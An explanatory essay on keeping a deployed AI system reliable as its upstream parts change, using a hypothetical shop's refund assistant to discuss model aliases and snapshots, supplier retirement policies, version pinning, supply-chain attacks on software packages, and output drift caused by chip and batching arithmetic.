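# Keeping AI systems reliable and safe when their chips, models, data and web services keep changing

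## What a deployed AI system is built from, and why its parts keep changing

A deployed AI system is one that people outside the development team use for real work. It usually consists of a trained model and a good deal of ordinary software, and the organisation responsible for it rarely owns all of either. That organisation may rent computing power, call a model that another company runs, read documents that a different department edits, and send requests to websites it doesn't control. An *upstream part* is anything the system depends on that another team or someone outside the organisation can change. When an upstream part changes, the system's behaviour can change too, even if nobody has modified the system itself.

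A hypothetical online shop has a refund assistant. Customers write to it, and it decides whether the shop owes them money and, if so, pays them.

### One refund, step by step

A customer writes to a shop to say that a kettle arrived cracked and to ask for a refund. The message first reaches the *harness*, the code and prompts around the model that determine what the model sees and which tools it can call. (For coding agents, *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) lists the system prompt, the tools and the management of the conversation history.) The shop's engineers built the harness on an open-source package that other people maintain. The harness combines the customer's message with the shop's standing instructions, a list of tools, and whatever passages of the refund policy look relevant. Those passages come from a copy of the policy documents, and a nightly job refreshes that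 copy.

The harness sends the bundle to an *endpoint*, the address where a supplier serves one model. *Serving software* then runs the model on the supplier's chips and returns its output. The shop asks for the model by an *alias*, a name that the supplier can point at a newer version. It could instead ask for a *snapshot*, a version with a fixed and usually dated name. Neither name identifies the chips or the serving software that produced the answer.

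The model returns a request to read the parcel's page on the carrier's tracking website. The model supplier's own fetching service reads the page, and few shops would think to list that service as part of their system. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, put test pages on sites they controlled and asked commercial AI search services about them. No service read content that appeared only through JavaScript, the code that fills in a page after it loads. After a page changed, answers from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could reflect the old version for 30 minutes to a day or more. The assistant may therefore report that a parcel is "in transit" hours after it has arrived.

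Next the harness gets a score from a fraud classifier, a small model that the shop's data team retrains every week on rented chips. The score is low, so the model outputs a call to the payment tool, a payment company moves the money, and the customer gets a reply. The whole process takes a few seconds and involves six organisations.

| Part | Who controls it | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and serving software | Model supplier | Chip type, numerical precision, software version |
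| Hosted model | Model supplier | The version behind the alias, safety filters, whether it is still on offer |
| Harness | Shop's engineers, package maintainers | Prompt wording, tool list, trimming of long conversations |
| Policy documents | Shop's legal department | Rules, wording, file layout |
| Fraud classifier | Shop's data team, on a rental firm's chips | Training data, inputs, the weekly version |
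| Payment tool | Payment company | Required fields, limits, tool description |
| Tracking page | Carrier, and the model supplier's fetcher | Layout, wording, age of the stored copy |

The shop can draw up this table, but it cannot inspect most of the parts listed in it. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) use a customer-service chatbot as an example and argue that each party typically sees and controls only what it manages, so nobody observes the whole system. They borrow a comparison with soup, whose ingredients blend, so an off taste may come from a combination rather than a single ingredient. Their argument is conceptual and includes no measurements, but it fits the refund assistant. Even the parts in use differ between requests, since the assistant may never visit the tracking page if the customer's delivery is not in dispute.

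### How often something changes

Such a system can fairly be called "daily-updated", though its parts change at different rates. The policy documents may change every day, and web pages can change at any hour. Software packages change almost daily. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports between 1.5 and 18 releases a week for five open-source harnesses for coding agents, against 0.6 to 0.8 for two conventional developer tools over the same period. It also shows one harness installing an update without any action by the user. Models and chips change more slowly, over weeks or months.

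With many parts, slow turnover in each still adds up. Suppose a system has *n* parts, and each changes on a given day with probability *p*, independently of the rest. The chance that none changes is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one change is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 30 parts with a 1% daily chance each, that gives

1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 0.26,

or 26% on any day. These figures are illustrative; nobody measured them. A part with a 1% daily chance changes about once in a hundred days, which will seem stable to whoever looks after it. Thirty of them produce a change on one day in four, and in 88% of weeks. With 300 parts, not an outlandish number once someone counts software packages, the daily figure is 95%.

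A supplier may release a new model and new serving software on the same day. When changes cluster like this, fewer days have a change than the independence assumption implies, but a fault on one of those days has more possible causes.

### Words for what goes wrong

*Reliability* is how consistently a system does its job under the conditions it meets in use. The refund assistant is reliable if customers who are owed money get the right sum, in the Christmas rush as well as in a quiet week. *Safety* means avoiding serious harm, even when the job goes wrong. An assistant that pays honest customers promptly but occasionally reveals a stranger's home address is fairly reliable but unsafe, while one that hands every awkward case to a clerk may be safe but not very useful.

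A *regression* is something that worked before a change and fails after it. For example, the assistant used to offer a partial refund for a scratched toaster, but it refuses after the supplier points the alias at a newer version of the model. This is a regression even though the newer model may well be better on average.

Regressions are easier to handle when they produce an error message. The textbook chapter *Robust AI* says that traditional software often fails loudly, with a crash or an error, while machine learning systems often fail silently by returning a wrong answer in the usual format. A *silent change* is one after which calls still succeed but results differ. Suppose the carrier redesigns its tracking page so that JavaScript fills in the delivery date. The page still loads, but the text that reaches the model contains no date. The assistant treats the parcel as lost and refunds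 it, and the logs show no error. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) gives the example of a team that updates a model with a new tokenisation scheme (the way it cuts text into units), after which a downstream system begins to misjudge sentiment and alters business reports.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs a system was built or tested on and those it now receives. The fraud classifier was trained on claims from people who had bought the goods. In January, many claims come from people who received the goods as gifts. Their names and addresses do not match the order, so the classifier rates many of these claims as likely fraud.

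The gift claims came from a change in the world, which is one of three sources a problem can have. A part can change, as when the supplier updates the model. The world can change while every part stays the same, as when the postal service goes on strike or fraudsters learn a new trick. Or the shop can move the system to a new setting, for example by opening in Germany, where consumer law is different and customers write in German. All three can produce the same complaint, that the assistant has started refusing people it should pay, but they need different fixes. Going back to the previous version fixes only a problem caused by a changed part. A strike calls for new instructions or new data, and the German launch calls for tests that nobody has written yet.

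People often blame the wrong part when an AI system fails. Ben Sghaier and colleagues observed that when a coding agent got worse after a harness update, users regularly blamed the model. In an IEEE Computer Society opinion piece, *Why Most AI Failures Are Systems Failures, Not Model Failures*, Vardhan (2026) attributes most failures to the data pipelines, routing and infrastructure around the model. He gives no counts, so "most" is a practitioner's impression.

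### Why learned parts are more exposed

A programmer can specify that the shop's payment form must always reject a card number with a wrong check digit, and a test catches any update that breaks this rule. Nobody can write an equivalent specification for the fraud classifier, so tests can only sample its behaviour. If anyone could list the conditions that make a claim fraudulent, the shop would program the list instead of training a model. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) argues from experience at Google that teams need machine learning in exactly those cases where they cannot express the desired behaviour in code without relying on outside data.

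Their second point is that when a model combines several inputs, a change in the distribution of one may change the importance, weights or use of all the others. Adding or removing an input can do the same. Sculley and colleagues named this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and extended it to training settings, sampling methods and data selection.

In the shop, for example, the classifier has long relied on the carrier's "delivered" flag, because it is reasonable to suspect a customer who says a delivered parcel never arrived. The carrier then starts setting the flag when the van leaves the depot. The flag no longer reliably shows that a parcel arrived, so the next weekly training run gives it less weight and gives more to the age of the customer's account. New customers start getting refusals, although nobody changed the account-age data.

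Fixing an error in a model's input data can make the model less accurate if it was trained on the faulty data. Suppose a bug had been counting every past refund twice, and the classifier had learned to treat "four" as normal for someone with two. When the other team fixes the bug, the counts halve and serial claimants look less suspicious. Sculley and colleagues describe this problem, and also warn about cut-off scores that people set by hand. If the shop refuses every claim above 0.8 and a retrained classifier gives higher scores to all claims, the old cut-off will be wrong as soon as the new classifier is in use.

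"Everything" is an exaggeration, since many changes have no noticeable effect. The paper reports experience and gives no figures for how often the principle holds. It does establish that nobody can assume a change will have a small effect just because the change is small or well intended.

### What hosted models and agents have added

The AI systems of 2015 mostly produced a score or a ranking, and the firm that used the model had often trained it. *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems* (Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu, 2026) argues that an organisation that builds on a hosted model rents part of the intelligence, and that a prompt that worked before a supplier's update may behave differently after it. Systems now also act on their output. The refund assistant sends money itself, whereas a bad score from an older system had no effect until someone used it.

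A prompt usually specifies less of what a model should do than its writer supposes. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks and wrote prompts that each stated only some of them. In 41.1% of cases, the models still met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. But when the researchers moved the same prompts between versions of GPT-4o and of Llama 3, 22.9% of cases got worse, and drops of more than 20% were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. One GPT-4o update made the model 14% less likely to mention customer support information, a requirement that a shop would be unlikely to write down if the model had always met it.

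Those models date from 2024, and the rates probably do not apply to current ones, which follow instructions much better. The asymmetry seems more likely to last, because a supplier can test whether a model follows instructions but cannot test for habits that customers rely on and have never mentioned. Writing down every requirement did not help either, since performance fell by as much as 19% as the prompts grew to include more of them.

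The tool list has become another set of interacting inputs, because changing one tool's description can affect how often an AI agent uses the others. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) reports that some edits to a tool's description increased its use up to ten times, with the tool itself unchanged. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) covers MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol. It reports that servers with better descriptions had up to a 260% higher chance of being selected over functionally equivalent ones. So if the payment company rewrites the description of its store-credit tool, the assistant may start giving store credit where it used to give cash refunds, and checks on the cash-refund tool will find no fault.

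Adding tools can also make a system worse at earlier tasks. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) kept the model fixed and added tools, reusable procedures or specialist agents around it, without removing any. Performance on earlier tasks fell by 12.1% as tools accumulated, by 13.8% with procedures and by 46.4% with agents. Yet having more tools helped overall in the larger of its two tool tests, where agents with the full catalogue solved 30.2% of tasks, against 26.0% for agents given only the tools each task required.

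Before-and-after comparisons of this kind need caution because agents vary from run to run. A single failed task after an update is therefore weak evidence against the update. When Liu and Han swapped one coding harness for another, a median of 13% of outcomes on a set of hard tasks changed. The same share changed when they reran the same harness with no changes. Some pairings of harness and model did show real effects, as when one harness trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another.

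Agents also carry memory and learned skills from one job to the next, so the same change can cause an obvious error for one user and unnoticed damage for another. *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (Qian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into model, tools, memory, learned skills and policy constraints, each of which can change independently. It gives the hypothetical example of a reimbursement agent whose reporting service renames the field for how long to keep records. If the user has no saved procedures, the agent hits an error and stops. If the user has a stored monthly-report procedure, the agent may try to repair the call, write bad entries into the report tables and carry the old retention rule into later compliance checks.

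### Refusing changes or accepting them

The simplest defence is *pinning*, which means naming one exact version of a part so that the system does not adopt newer ones automatically. Sculley and colleagues recommend keeping a frozen copy of an unstable input until someone has vetted the new one, but they note that the copy can go stale and that several versions must be maintained at once. A shop that freezes its policy documents will keep quoting last year's rules. If it freezes its payment library, it keeps any security hole that the next release fixes. The supplier will eventually withdraw the frozen model, and the shop cannot freeze the carrier's website.

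A part that stays the same can also fail when something it depends on changes. Sculley and colleagues describe a model that uses both old and new product numbers after a change of numbering scheme. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers. Everyone had thought they were redundant, but the model still relied on them for some products.

Accepting every update can also make a system worse. Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran 35 successive releases of one coding harness, Qwen Code, on the same 50 tasks with the model held fixed. They found no statistically significant gain in tasks solved, though 50 tasks are too few to rule out a modest one. Later releases used nearly twice as many tokens, the units of text by which suppliers bill. Every example of degradation they documented had passed the project's own automated checks.

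If the shop refuses changes, its system therefore becomes outdated or insecure, but accepting them all means running a system it hasn't tested. It may not have time to test each change in full either. If each of thirty parts has an illustrative 1% chance of changing on a given day, a change arrives every 3.3 days on average, and a shop whose full test takes four days would fall steadily behind. It has to decide which parts to keep fixed and which changes to test in full.

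## Recording every part and deciding which versions to freeze

Before the shop's engineers decide whether to freeze a part or accept its updates, they need to know which exact version is running, who is responsible for it, how much notice they get before it changes, what could replace it, and how badly a faulty change would hurt customers. If they record these facts in advance, nobody has to look for them when refunds stop working.

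### Building the record

Working from logs is safest, since people forget parts such as the model supplier's page-fetching service. An engineer takes one finished refund and lists every program, document and outside service the request used, then does the same for refunds that went differently.

For the hosted model, the engineer records the model name the harness requests and, if the supplier returns one, the name that comes back with the answer. If the two differ, the requested name is an alias or the supplier has redirected the call.

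The shop can then pin a part, follow its updates automatically, or keep its own copy. Pinning suits a part, such as the payment tool, that has a fixed name and could do more damage by changing unexpectedly than by being a few weeks out of date. Automatic updates suit the policy documents, which have to stay current. Keeping its own copy makes sense when the shop may need to go back to an old version that nobody else will keep.

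Here is the finished record for the refund assistant, with invented entries.

| Part | Version in use | Owner at the shop | Notice | Replacement | Worst likely harm | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | One snapshot, by full name | Assistant team | 60 days | Successor model, or a second supplier's | Wrong refunds to many customers | Pin |
| Chips and serving software | Unknown | Assistant team | None | None | Small shifts in decisions | Follow (no alternative) |
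| Harness packages | Lock file of 4 December | Assistant team | None | Previous lock file | Stolen payment keys | Pin, review weekly |
| Policy documents | Copy of 5 December, 02:00 | Legal | Same day | Previous night's copy | Refunds under the wrong rule | Follow, keep old copies |
| Fraud classifier | Week 49, with its training data | Data team | One week | Week 48 | Honest customers refused | Own copy |
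| Payment tool | Interface version 3 | Finance | 90 days | A clerk pays by hand | Double payments | Pin |
| Tracking page | Text and time of each visit | Delivery team | None | A clerk calls the carrier | Refunds for delivered parcels | Follow, store what was read |

Entries of "unknown" or "none" are useful because they mark the parts where no contract or version number protects the shop, so it can rely only on its own checks.

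### What a fixed name leaves open

The shop has been calling its model by an alias, but the record commits it to using a snapshot instead. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic commits to not updating the weights (the numbers a model learned in training) or the configuration behind an existing model name. The request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which picks each word from the model's probabilities, can still change. Anthropic describes the resulting differences as occasional and minor, and says an infrastructure update is the most likely cause when a stable model starts to behave differently. But changes that are minor on average could still matter to the shop. For example, a safety filter that became stricter about injuries could block a customer's account of a burn from the cracked kettle before it reached the model.

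An engineer can't tell from a model's name whether it is a snapshot or an alias. Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot even though its name has no date, while the similar-looking claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias for the most recent dated version of that model. The company changed its naming scheme between the two, so the engineer has to look up each name.

Some teams also reach their models through a gateway, a service that forwards calls to many suppliers and can try another route when one fails. Vercel found that about 3.5% of requests through its gateway succeeded only after such a fallback (*AI Gateway production index*, 2026). If a team has listed a different model as its fallback, a few answers in every hundred may come from that model instead of the pinned one, so the fallback model needs its own entry in the record.

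### What suppliers promise, and how a pin ends

Pinning a model version works only as long as the supplier keeps serving it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, except when there are safety or compliance concerns. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice for publicly released models. Google defines a "stable" name as one that points to a specific model, and says stable models "usually don't change".

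| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed names | Dated, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07 | Every full model name, with or without a date | "Stable" names, with the word "usually" |
| Moving names | Plain names, such as gpt-5 | Short names of models before version 4.6 | Names ending in "latest", with two weeks' notice of a switch |
| Notice of retirement | Six months; three for specialised variants; possibly two weeks for previews | 60 days | At least two weeks for previews; two to four weeks in recent stable cases |
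| Calls after retirement | Fail | Fail with a "not found" error | Often go to another model |

These periods are short compared with the life of a shop. OpenAI is due to shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after the date in the snapshot's name. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, after fourteen months. On 23 November it announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. That is exactly 60 days' notice, and for a retailer it includes the whole Christmas rush. OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, from 14 October to 14 January, although they appear to be generally available models, and its stated minimum for those is six months.

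Changing the model's name in the harness may not be enough either. Many older harnesses set a "temperature", which controls how random a model's wording is. Anthropic recommends Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the successor to Sonnet 4.5, but its newer models reject any temperature other than the default. Testing tools can also be shut down. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its hosted evaluation service, which some customers have probably used to compare models. The record should list such tools next to the parts they test.

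Google's policy is the most awkward for anyone who pins a model version, because calls to a pinned name can start going to a different model. Its documentation gave gemini-3.5-flash as an example of a stable name. On 8 October 2026, according to Google's release notes, calls to that name began going to gemini-3.6-flash, and calls to gemini-3.7-flash, then eight weeks old, began going to gemini-3.8-flash. In September, Google had described its 2.5 models as "not deprecated" and available until further notice. It gave that notice on 2 November, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of Google's announcements. Since 1 December, calls to gemini-2.5-pro have gone to gemini-3.8-flash, which also requires changes to the format of some requests. On Google Cloud, a separate service that also sells Gemini models, calls to a retired model produce errors, so what happens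 when a model is retired depends on where the shop bought it.

When a supplier retires a model, an error is safer than rerouting for a system that pays out money. If calls fail, refunds stop, someone notices, and clerks take over. If the supplier reroutes the calls, refunds continue on a model that nobody at the shop has tested. This change can go unnoticed even if the supplier announced it, because announcements often reach an inbox that nobody reads. Rerouting would be more convenient for a program that drafts product descriptions. A stable name that the supplier may reroute is, in practice, an alias that rarely changes, and the shop should record it as one.

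DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that also publishes its models' weights, shows how quickly such plans can change. On 10 September 2026 DeepSeek (2026) gave four days' notice that it would send all calls for V4 Pro, its larger model, to the new V4.1 Flash. It redirected two older Flash names immediately. According to Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026), the company dropped the V4 Pro plan before it took effect. By DeepSeek's own scores, the new model was much better at one coding test (74.2 against 62.7) and worse at a broad test of expert knowledge (36.8 against 42.7), so whether rerouting would have helped customers depended on their work. On 17 October DeepSeek put new weights behind the name deepseek-flash, at the same price. It had done something similar in August, when it released the final V4 Pro and presented "model names remain unchanged" as a convenience for users.

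Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, a customer can avoid all this by running its own copy. Yotta Labs, which has a commercial interest because it rents out chips, puts the V4 Flash files at 167 gigabytes, small enough for two of Nvidia's H200 chips. V4.1 Flash takes about 510 gigabytes and in practice needs a server with eight of them. A shop that runs its own copy decides when to retire the model, but it also becomes responsible for the serving software and safety filters that the supplier used to maintain. The hardware and maintenance are hard to justify for a few thousand refunds a month.

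A government can force a provider to withdraw a model without the usual notice period. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended access three days later because of a US export-control directive. By its fourth day of availability, the model was receiving 22 requests for every 100 sent to Claude Opus 4.8, so some customers must have had to switch overnight. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that Fable 5 returned on 1 July. When a model is withdrawn this suddenly, the "replacement" column is useful only if it names a model the shop has already tried.

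Suppose a full test takes four days and a careful release another two weeks. The total of 18 days fits within a 60-day notice period but not a 14-day one. A shop whose supplier gives two weeks' notice therefore has to start testing when a successor comes out, before the old model has a retirement date. It can also have a program check the dates every morning. OpenAI publishes a machine-readable shutdown date for each retiring model, and Anthropic lists a date for each active model before which it does not expect to retire it. For Claude Haiku 4.5 that date was 15 October 2026, so its 60-day notice period could start at any time.

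### How quickly users leave old versions

Most customers that Vercel can observe switch models long before a supplier forces them to. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took most of the Sonnet family's traffic in its first full month, although Vercel kept the older versions available. In November, Cawley (2026) reported in *Teams are moving to new models* that models in Vercel's data had a half-life of six weeks and that most traffic ran on models less than two months old. If this means that a model's traffic halves every six weeks, about 5% (0.5^(26/6)) remains after six months, and a customer who waits out OpenAI's full notice period would be among the last to leave.

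Vercel's published indexes come from its own gateway's routing records and measure volume in tokens, not customers, so a few heavy users can move the figures a lot. Customers also pay for a gateway partly to make switching easy. The six-week figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a bank or a hospital changes models, and Vercel has a commercial interest in frequent switching. The figure still suggests that new models tempt teams to upgrade more often than retirements force them to. Keeping old snapshots available also costs suppliers money, and Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones.

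### Security repairs and poisoned updates

For ordinary software, an old version can be more dangerous than a new one. On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to "PHP rushes out emergency patches" (The Next Web, October 2026). Word leaked early, and "PHP2Shell postmortem" (TechTarget, December 2026) describes how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, though SC Media UK (October 2026) found no reports of mass exploitation. A team that had frozen PHP until its next quarterly review would have been exposed to a published attack for weeks.

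But updates can also carry attacks. LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets a harness call models from many suppliers in one format. According to its maintainers, attackers uploaded two versions in March 2026 that stole passwords and keys from the machines that installed them. The Python package index withdrew both within hours, but the attack still affected anyone whose build system fetched the newest version in that time. Customers who ran the project's official container image were unaffected because that image pins its packages.

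A shop can weigh the two dangers with a little arithmetic. Let *p* be the chance that a new release is malicious, and *h* the chance per day that someone exploits the hole that the release closes. Assume for simplicity that either disaster would cost the same. Waiting *d* days before installing avoids at most *p* of risk, if other people find the malicious code in that time, and adds about *d* × *h*. Waiting therefore pays only when

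*h* < *p* / *d*.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that one release in 10,000 is malicious and the shop waits seven days. The threshold is then about one in 70,000 per day. An ordinary release fixes no known security flaw, so *h* is close to zero and the shop should wait. Once attackers have working code to exploit a flaw, *h* is far above the threshold and the shop should install the fix at once. Better estimates would rarely change the decision, because *h* is usually so far from the threshold.

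So the default is to let each new package version age for a week before normal testing, but to skip the wait when the version repairs a known flaw in code the shop runs. An attacker could label a malicious release as an urgent repair, so an engineer first confirms that the repair is genuine through a second channel, such as the maintainers' security page or a national cybersecurity agency. The shop should take the smallest update that contains the repair, since jumping to the newest version brings unrelated changes. If even a short test takes longer than the shop can safely wait, the shop can reduce its exposure, as the BBC did. It can have clerks handle refunds until the test is finished.

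This rule works less well for hosted models. A supplier may fix a safety problem in a model by issuing a new snapshot, but it rarely describes the problem as precisely as a notice about a package flaw would, so the customer cannot estimate *h*. The shop can still treat a new snapshot as a repair if there is a known way to extract other customers' addresses from the old one, and as an ordinary release if the new one is only better at mathematics.

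### What lock files and bills of materials can prove

When a part arrives as a file, standard tools can show which version is running. A *lock file* lists the exact version of every package in a program, including the packages that other packages need. Engineers usually store it with the code so that builds a month apart install the same versions. Most lock files also contain *checksums*, which are short numbers computed from a file's contents. In practice, any change to the file produces a different checksum. If the fraud classifier's file no longer matches its checksum, the file has been altered or damaged.

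Recording a file's checksum doesn't help if the file is already malicious. A *digital signature* adds evidence about who published the file, but an attacker may have stolen the publisher's key, or the publisher may become malicious. In September 2025, Koi Security reported on postmark-mcp, an MCP server that lets agents send email. After fifteen harmless versions, its publisher added a line of code that copied every message to an outside address, and the publisher's signature on that version would still have been valid.

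A *bill of materials* is a list of a system's components in a format that software can read. When someone reports a flaw in a software package, an organization can search its bills of materials for that package instead of asking every team. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now cover AI. SPDX 3.0 has sections for models and datasets, with fields for a model's training, known limits and measured performance. CycloneDX has supported machine learning models since version 1.5 and can attach a model card, a short description of a model's intended uses and test results.

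The performance fields come closest to describing behaviour, but they contain only what the developer measured on its own tasks before release. For a hosted model, the shop cannot fill in most fields because it never receives a file to inspect or a list of training data. Even a correct and complete bill of materials would show an investigator that the model changed on Tuesday but not that customers had stopped getting partial refunds for scratched toasters.

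### Treating a hosted model as a dependency

Researchers have the same problem when they publish results from a hosted model that later changes. *Position: ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies* (2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), proposes that the conference require a small package of evidence with any paper whose main claims depend materially on such a model. The package would contain a few probes that check properties that should never change, a record of where the results came from, and a script that reruns the probes later at limited cost. The paper also proposes that suppliers version their models' behaviour and publish machine-readable changelogs. It predicts that results would replicate more consistently and that people would find out sooner why a result had stopped reproducing, though these predictions still need to be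 checked.

The paper's examples of unchanging properties are output format, tool use and refusals. For the shop's refund assistant, these could become "every payment call includes an order number", "the assistant checks the order before it pays" and "the assistant never gives out another customer's address". An engineer could write twenty probes for properties like these in an afternoon, run them on the day the shop pins a model, and store the results with the record.

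Twenty probes would still miss many problems. If a change breaks one case in fifty, and each probe tests a case drawn independently at random, the chance that at least one of twenty fails is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. Raising that chance to 95% takes around 150 probes. Probes of this kind are good at catching a broken format, which tends to affect nearly every call, but they can easily miss a slightly less generous refund policy.

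Retirement is a harder problem for the proposal, because a rerun script needs a model to run against. Anthropic gave notice on 14 April 2026 that Claude Opus 4 would retire on 15 June. If a paper submitted to ICML in January used that model through Anthropic's own service, nobody could rerun its experiments there at the time of the conference in July. It is worse if a supplier redirects the old model name to a different model, because the script would finish normally and compare the published results with the wrong model's. The script should therefore record the model name the service returns and stop if it has changed, although this won't catch the switch if the supplier still returns the old name.

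The shop can't reinstall a hosted model from a stored file, as an engineer could with a five-year-old package, so the version number in its record may identify a model it can never run again. The shop should therefore keep the model's actual answers to the probes, not just a note that it passed. After the retirement date, those answers are the only evidence the shop has of how the old model treated a customer with a cracked kettle.

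## Moving a model to different chips or serving software

A supplier can move a model to different chips or upgrade its serving software without changing the model's weights or name. The shop's record lists the versions of the chips and the software as "unknown", so the shop can judge the effect of either change only by comparing new answers with the ones it stored when it pinned the model.

### Why models move

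A supplier may need several kinds of chip to get enough capacity. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published by Anthropic, says that this mix provides the capacity and geographic spread to serve users worldwide. Two refund requests sent a minute apart can run on hardware from different makers. Price matters too, especially for the shop's data team, which rents whatever chips are cheap that week. The law can also force a move. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required a licence for advanced chips destined for data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

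### How identical weights produce different text

A language model produces text one token at a time. For each token, the chips do billions of multiplications and additions to compute a probability for every candidate, and the serving software picks one. Under *greedy decoding* (a temperature of zero), it always picks the most probable candidate. If the arithmetic were exact, the same weights and prompt would then produce the same text every time.

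Chips round their results. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps seven binary digits after the leading 1. The next number above 1 that BF16 can represent is 1.0078125. The 32-bit format FP32 keeps 23 digits after the leading 1, so the gaps between the numbers it can represent are far smaller.

When a computer rounds after each addition, the order of the numbers can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0, whose exact sum is 1.0043. In the 16-bit format BF16, the next number after 1.0 is 1.0078125, and any result between the two rounds to the closer one. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1.0 to that gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078125. Adding 0.0016 to 1.0 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1.0, and adding 0.0027 then rounds down to 1.0 again.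 In FP32, both orders give the same answer.

A GPU splits a long sum into pieces, adds up the pieces in parallel and then combines the subtotals. How it splits the sum depends on the type of chip, the number of chips and the *kernel*, the small program that carries out one operation on the chip. Software often chooses kernels by timing several and keeping the fastest. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran one such search on three Nvidia GPUs for nine typical matrix multiplications. The search picked the same settings on all three GPUs for only three of the nine. When the researchers repeated the search on one GPU, it picked different settings for one of the nine because the candidates were almost equally fast.

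The split also depends on how busy the server is. To save time, a server processes several customers' requests together in a *batch*. The batch size varies with load, and many kernels divide their sums differently for different batch sizes. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He and others published in September 2025 on Thinking Machines' *Connectionism* blog, argues that this is the main reason the same prompt gets different answers from the same endpoint. The post points out that most kernels give identical results when they repeat an identical calculation, which counts against the usual explanation that parallel operations finish in an unpredictable order. A passage quoted by Willison (2025) applies the post's explanation to TPUs and ordinary processors too. So even on the same chip, the refund assistant may answer the same request differently at four in the morning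 than during the Christmas rush.

A tiny numerical difference changes the text only where two candidate tokens are almost equally likely. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same prompt, "have" was at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%. Each run chose its more probable word, and every later token then followed from different text. Suppose the refund assistant is reasoning about the kettle, and "damaged in transit" and "damaged after delivery" are almost equally likely. The policy treats the two cases differently, so a rounding error could determine whether the customer gets a refund.

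Cooper and colleagues measured how often this can happen. They define the margin at each token as the difference between the logarithms of the top two probabilities. A margin of 0.1 means that the leader is about 10% more likely than the runner-up, and around 1% of tokens had a margin that small. Moving a BF16 model from one GPU type to another typically shifted the margin by 0.063. For small shifts, the share of tokens at risk is roughly proportional to the shift, with a constant *ρ* of 0.06 to 0.17 depending on the model. Only half the shifts go in the direction that closes the gap, so the chance that a given token flips is about

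*p* = ½ × *ρ* × shift.

With *ρ* = 0.1, *p* is 0.3%. The chance that a text of *L* tokens diverges somewhere is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*, or about 6% for a 20-token tool call, 47% for a 200-token reply and 96% for 1,000 tokens of reasoning. These figures are rough because the calculation treats every shift as typical. The researchers' fuller version, which uses the whole spread of shifts, tended to predict somewhat more divergence than they measured (the median ratio was 1.5). Longer texts are more likely to diverge, which is why models that reason at length before answering are the least repeatable.

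### How far scores and answers move

Yuan and colleagues ran four open-weight models, two of them reasoning models, with greedy decoding. They used every combination of two GPU types (Nvidia's L40S and A100), two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32), for 12 configurations in all. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across configurations, in percentage points. AIME'24 and MATH500 are sets of competition mathematics problems.

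| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The 9.15-point variation on AIME'24 is large partly because the test has only 30 problems, so a single answer moves the score by 3.3 points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model varied by 1.04 points. If answers flipped independently at the same rate on both tests, MATH500 would show about a quarter of the variation of AIME'24 (the square root of 30/500), so test size explains much of the gap but not all of it. AIME'24 also has harder problems with longer solutions, which probably accounts for some of the rest.

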